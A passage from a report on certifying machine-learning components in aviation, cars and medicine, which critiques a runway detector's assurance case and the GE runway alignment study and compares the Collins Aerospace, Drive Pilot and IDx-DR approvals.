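| 4. Noise, blur and changes in light do not cause misleading output | Proofs for sensor noise where tools can handle the network, and tests for the rest | Simulated weather that differs from real weather |
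| 5. The monitor catches 99 per cent of misleading outputs | 299 approaches with satellite errors of at most 20 metres | **Weakest link:** satellite errors may be larger when the camera fails |
| 6. The aircraft runs the version that the team tested | Configuration records, and a comparison of outputs on the target computer | A late change to the model or compiler |
| 7. The claims stay true in service | Monthly comparison of the detector's output with satellite positions | Slow detection of rare errors |

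The fifth claim is the weakest because it concerns the rare approaches on which the camera misleads, and the test for the third claim included none of these. The 299 approaches show only that the satellite position is usually accurate. A steep valley can affect both the satellite position and the camera by blocking satellite signals and putting half the runway in shadow. If large satellite errors were ten times as common on approaches where the camera fails, the monitor could miss 10 per cent of misleading outputs. The pilot could then receive an undetected misleading output on one approach in 10,000, ten times the limit.

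More ordinary approaches would not settle this. The developer has to record approaches at airports where something is likely to disturb both sensors.

None of the seven claims depends on an explanation of the network, but an applicant to EASA would have to add evidence for the explainability objectives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that tests on held-out data cannot be enough for an assurance case, and proposes monitoring the features that a landing network computes internally. Such features in the runway detector could help the developer find conditions missing from the second claim.

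### How an assessor attacks the case

GE researchers prepared *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) for the FAA. The report describes a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which calculates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A flight management system combines the results and steers through the autopilot. The report develops a method and does not present a finished safety case, so a real applicant would have to close the gaps below.

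Paul and colleagues base their argument on the FAA's three Overarching Properties. Innocuity, which means that nothing beyond the intended behaviour has an unacceptable effect, is the hardest to show because nobody can identify which parts of a network are unnecessary. Instead, they have the safety assessment identify every failure condition, and set a requirement on the network or a later part of the system to deal with each one. Their examples of failure conditions for the network are unfamiliar inputs and failures of robustness. They concede that proving the list complete is hard.

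An assessor can check the list against analyses of similar systems. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses an aircraft that taxis along a centreline at 25 knots, at dusk, on a wet runway in poor visibility. The paper lists markings that the camera cannot see as one cause of leaving the runway. A network that cannot see the centreline might follow some other line, and testing it only on images with clear markings would never reveal this.

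The assessor can also check that the requirements match the hazards. The GE examples require the network to calculate the angle, but none covers the sideways distance or sets a tolerance for either. Another of the requirements is that the flight management system announce a failure when all three sets of results disagree for ten cycles. The system would not announce a failure if two or more of the networks agreed on a wrong value.

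**Confirmation bias.** People who have spent years on a component tend to choose evidence that supports it and to read mixed results favourably. Paul and colleagues report these errors for a network trained on images from all four lighting conditions:

| Test images | Error |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

They take this as evidence that the network can generalise across conditions, but note that it does much worse at night. An assessor would begin with the night result, where the error is four to six times as large as in the others. A network trained only on night images had an even larger error, 21.6, so adding more night images may not solve the problem. The developers of the network had reduced each picture to 128 brightness values, which may not contain enough information in the dark. The error measure also adds squared metres to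 squared degrees, so an assessor cannot compare it directly with a safety limit set in metres or degrees.

One defence against bias is to separate the teams. Paul and colleagues bar development and qualification from using each other's data. Adding another reviewer's signature does less. Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a person's recorded acceptance gives a result authority without making it correct, and that over-reliance on automation affects experts as well as beginners. An assessor can reduce bias by writing down, before opening the test report, which results would disprove a claim.

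The proposed system has cameras on the nose and both wings, but the images in the GE study came only from a simulated camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft, moving along one runway. The results therefore provide no evidence about the views from the nose and left wing.

Version errors also arise late in a project. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the team develops the stop-sign detector with one software library and deploys it with a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification on the car's hardware. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance likewise requires an impact analysis when the target platform changes, and earlier certification does not carry over automatically. An assessor can quickly check for a version error by comparing the digital fingerprint of the model in the test log with that of the model in the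 product.

In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combine manual reviews and automated checks into a weighted score from 0 to 100. They label a score of 90 or more "Optimal Assurance", which they say indicates maximum reliability. If the robustness checks carried 10 per cent of the weight, a component that failed all of them and passed everything else would still receive that label. The score may help a team track its progress, but it does not correspond to any failure rate and so does not support a claim of maximum reliability.

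A safety case can also overstate what a real probability shows. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a runway detector fails in a simulator as the glide angle and the distance to the runway vary. This estimate depends on how common the researchers assumed each angle and distance to be, and it cannot support a claim about fog or glare.

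The runway detector's case has a smaller flaw of this kind. Its third and fifth claims each have 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both are true may be as low as 90 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for the pair, the developer could require 97.5 per cent for each, which takes 3,688 approaches instead of 2,995 and 368 satellite checks instead of 299. The first claim cannot be treated this way, because a review of the hazard list does not produce a probability that the list is complete.

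### Whether safety cases find faults

Evidence on whether safety cases work comes mostly from individual examples, and the best-known one is a failure. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the actual case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they left many hazards open or unclassified. The inquiry is strong evidence that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, but it also implies that the method could have worked.

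Most published safety cases for learned components come from research. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, following a process that produces 34 pieces of documentation. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends sepsis treatment. According to Paterson and colleagues, the sepsis team found the first two stages significantly challenging because the condition and the hospital setting are complex and highly uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers therefore worked together to define unsafe treatment.

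A tool for diagnosing prostate cancer gives the most direct evidence. During deployment, its users discovered that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. The discovery led the team to reopen the hazard analysis, and the requirement to keep the safety case up to date gave them a way to deal with the hazard.

These examples show that teams can use AMLAS, but not that it finds more faults than the same effort spent on testing, because there was no comparison group. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method and expect the next case studies to provide qualitative insights. An authority therefore has good reason to demand a safety case as an organised account of the evidence, but little reason to relax other requirements because a developer has written one.

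### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The clearest aviation precedent is Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins Aerospace wanted to replace a computationally intensive algorithm with a compact neural network, and chose this function as a low-risk trial. It is level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides.

FAA rules had no accepted method for showing that a neural network complied, so Collins used the issue paper process. It began by submitting a white paper, whose contents Bezzecchi and colleagues describe under three headings:

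- **Design and intended use:** the network's architecture and its operational design domain.
- **Training:** the datasets, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and parameter choices.
- **Verification:** test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

The FAA assessed this material within its existing certification framework. The two sides then agreed on how the new kinds of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

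The FAA did not let Collins provide less evidence on the grounds that the network was only a small part of a larger program, and it required the network to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional function. AIA, the American aerospace manufacturers' association, argues that a system using machine learning should also not face stricter safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk.

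The FAA approved only a means of compliance. Equipment containing the network still needs its own authorisation, and an aircraft maker or operator needs approval to install it. The precedent is also narrow, because the old algorithm can calculate a reference answer for any input, which gives the developer a specification to test against and as many labelled examples as it needs. A runway detector has neither advantage. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, give no error rates or dataset sizes and mention no robustness proof or explanation method, though the issue paper may require more than they describe.

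### EASA's first approvals

EASA has likewise used special conditions and Certification Review Items to apply its concept papers to individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several aircraft and equipment makers had applied and that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

Whether it did so remains unconfirmed. Ryan, reporting in September 2026, described proposed rules and demonstrations but no approved product. The systems on show included ten finalists, chosen from 50 submissions, in a competition that EASA called its AI Olympics. One of them helps flight crews compare options and leaves the decision to the pilot. Conference attendees voted for the winners, so a medal is not evidence of certification. Because the news report is short, and companies and regulators often keep project documents confidential, the lack of any mention of an approval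 is weak evidence that none exists.

Flight tests with a regulator are also easy to mistake for approval. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes tests of a neural network that guides small aircraft to the runway as a backup for satellite navigation. The system recognised runways both inside and outside its training data. The project was meant to assess the W-shaped process and inform future FAA policy.

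### An approved car and approved medical devices

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to. The authority granted the approval under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

The regulation's requirements apply to the car as a whole. The system must avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and its forward sensors must have a range of at least 46 metres. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system must stop the car. The manufacturer must submit its safety analyses for audit, and the authority checks the car's behaviour on a track and on the road. The regulation sets no error rate for a perception network and does not require an explanation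 of its outputs, but the car must record when the system was active and when it issued a takeover request.

Medicine has far more approvals. By mid-2025, the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Manufacturers brought most of these to market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to existing devices. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) notes that regulators had approved a growing number of such products under frameworks designed for rule-based software.

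The amount of public evidence varies greatly. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the public summaries reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the evaluation. For 93, the summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site. A summary can leave out studies that the FDA saw, so these figures may understate the evidence.

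IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, had much stronger support. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a primary care doctor one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or repeat the test in a year. No specialist has to interpret the images. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it.

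The FDA's conditions for this type of device also address robustness. The manufacturer must measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras, and may not treat several images of one patient as independent without justification. The conditions do not require the device to explain each result.

### What the authorities accepted and what the guidance asks

| | Cruise-level adviser | Drive Pilot | IDx-DR |
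|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Agreed means of compliance | Approval of a driving system | Authorisation of a device |
| Accuracy | Test results against the function's requirements | Collision avoidance and detection range of the whole system | Clinical study with sensitivity and specificity |
| Robustness | A defined operational design domain | Tests on track and road, and a safe stop if the driver does not respond | Variation between operators and cameras |
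| Explainability | None mentioned in the published account | Records of operation and requests to take over | Clear instructions and a simple result |
| Main protection | The pilot chooses the altitude | The driver takes over, or the car stops | Repeat screening after a year |

In its guidance, EASA asks for more evidence about the model itself than the public record shows for any of these products. This evidence includes a numerical bound on performance with new data, detailed checks on datasets and explanations for engineers. The authorities in the table relied more on how well the finished function performed and on limits to its use. For IDx-DR, this approach produced the most informative accuracy figure of the three. For Drive Pilot, the public requirements provide little information about the perception network, because the car may perform well due to its other sensors or its low speed.

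### Why approvals cluster where they do

This is partly because authorities planned it. The FAA wanted to begin with narrow advisory functions, and EASA initially excluded components at levels A and B. The existing software standard also fits best at level D, as *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues.

The evidence is also easier to obtain, because a looser failure limit takes far fewer successful trials to demonstrate. For more critical components, guidance still does not settle how much evidence is enough. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that a learned component needs but not the amount of each required at a given criticality. An applicant for a more critical function may therefore work for years on evidence that the authority then rejects.

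Human supervision adds a safeguard against part of the risk, but only if the person has time and information to act. A pilot has time to compare a suggested altitude with the flight plan, but nobody has time for such a check in the GE landing example. Paul and colleagues keep that system at level A whether or not a pilot can override it.

The approval of IDx-DR shows that an authority may accept a learned component that works without expert supervision, even if it misses about one diseased patient in eight. Diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly, so the next screening may still catch a missed case in time. No later check can help once an aircraft has left the runway, so the developer has to compensate through design or much stronger evidence.
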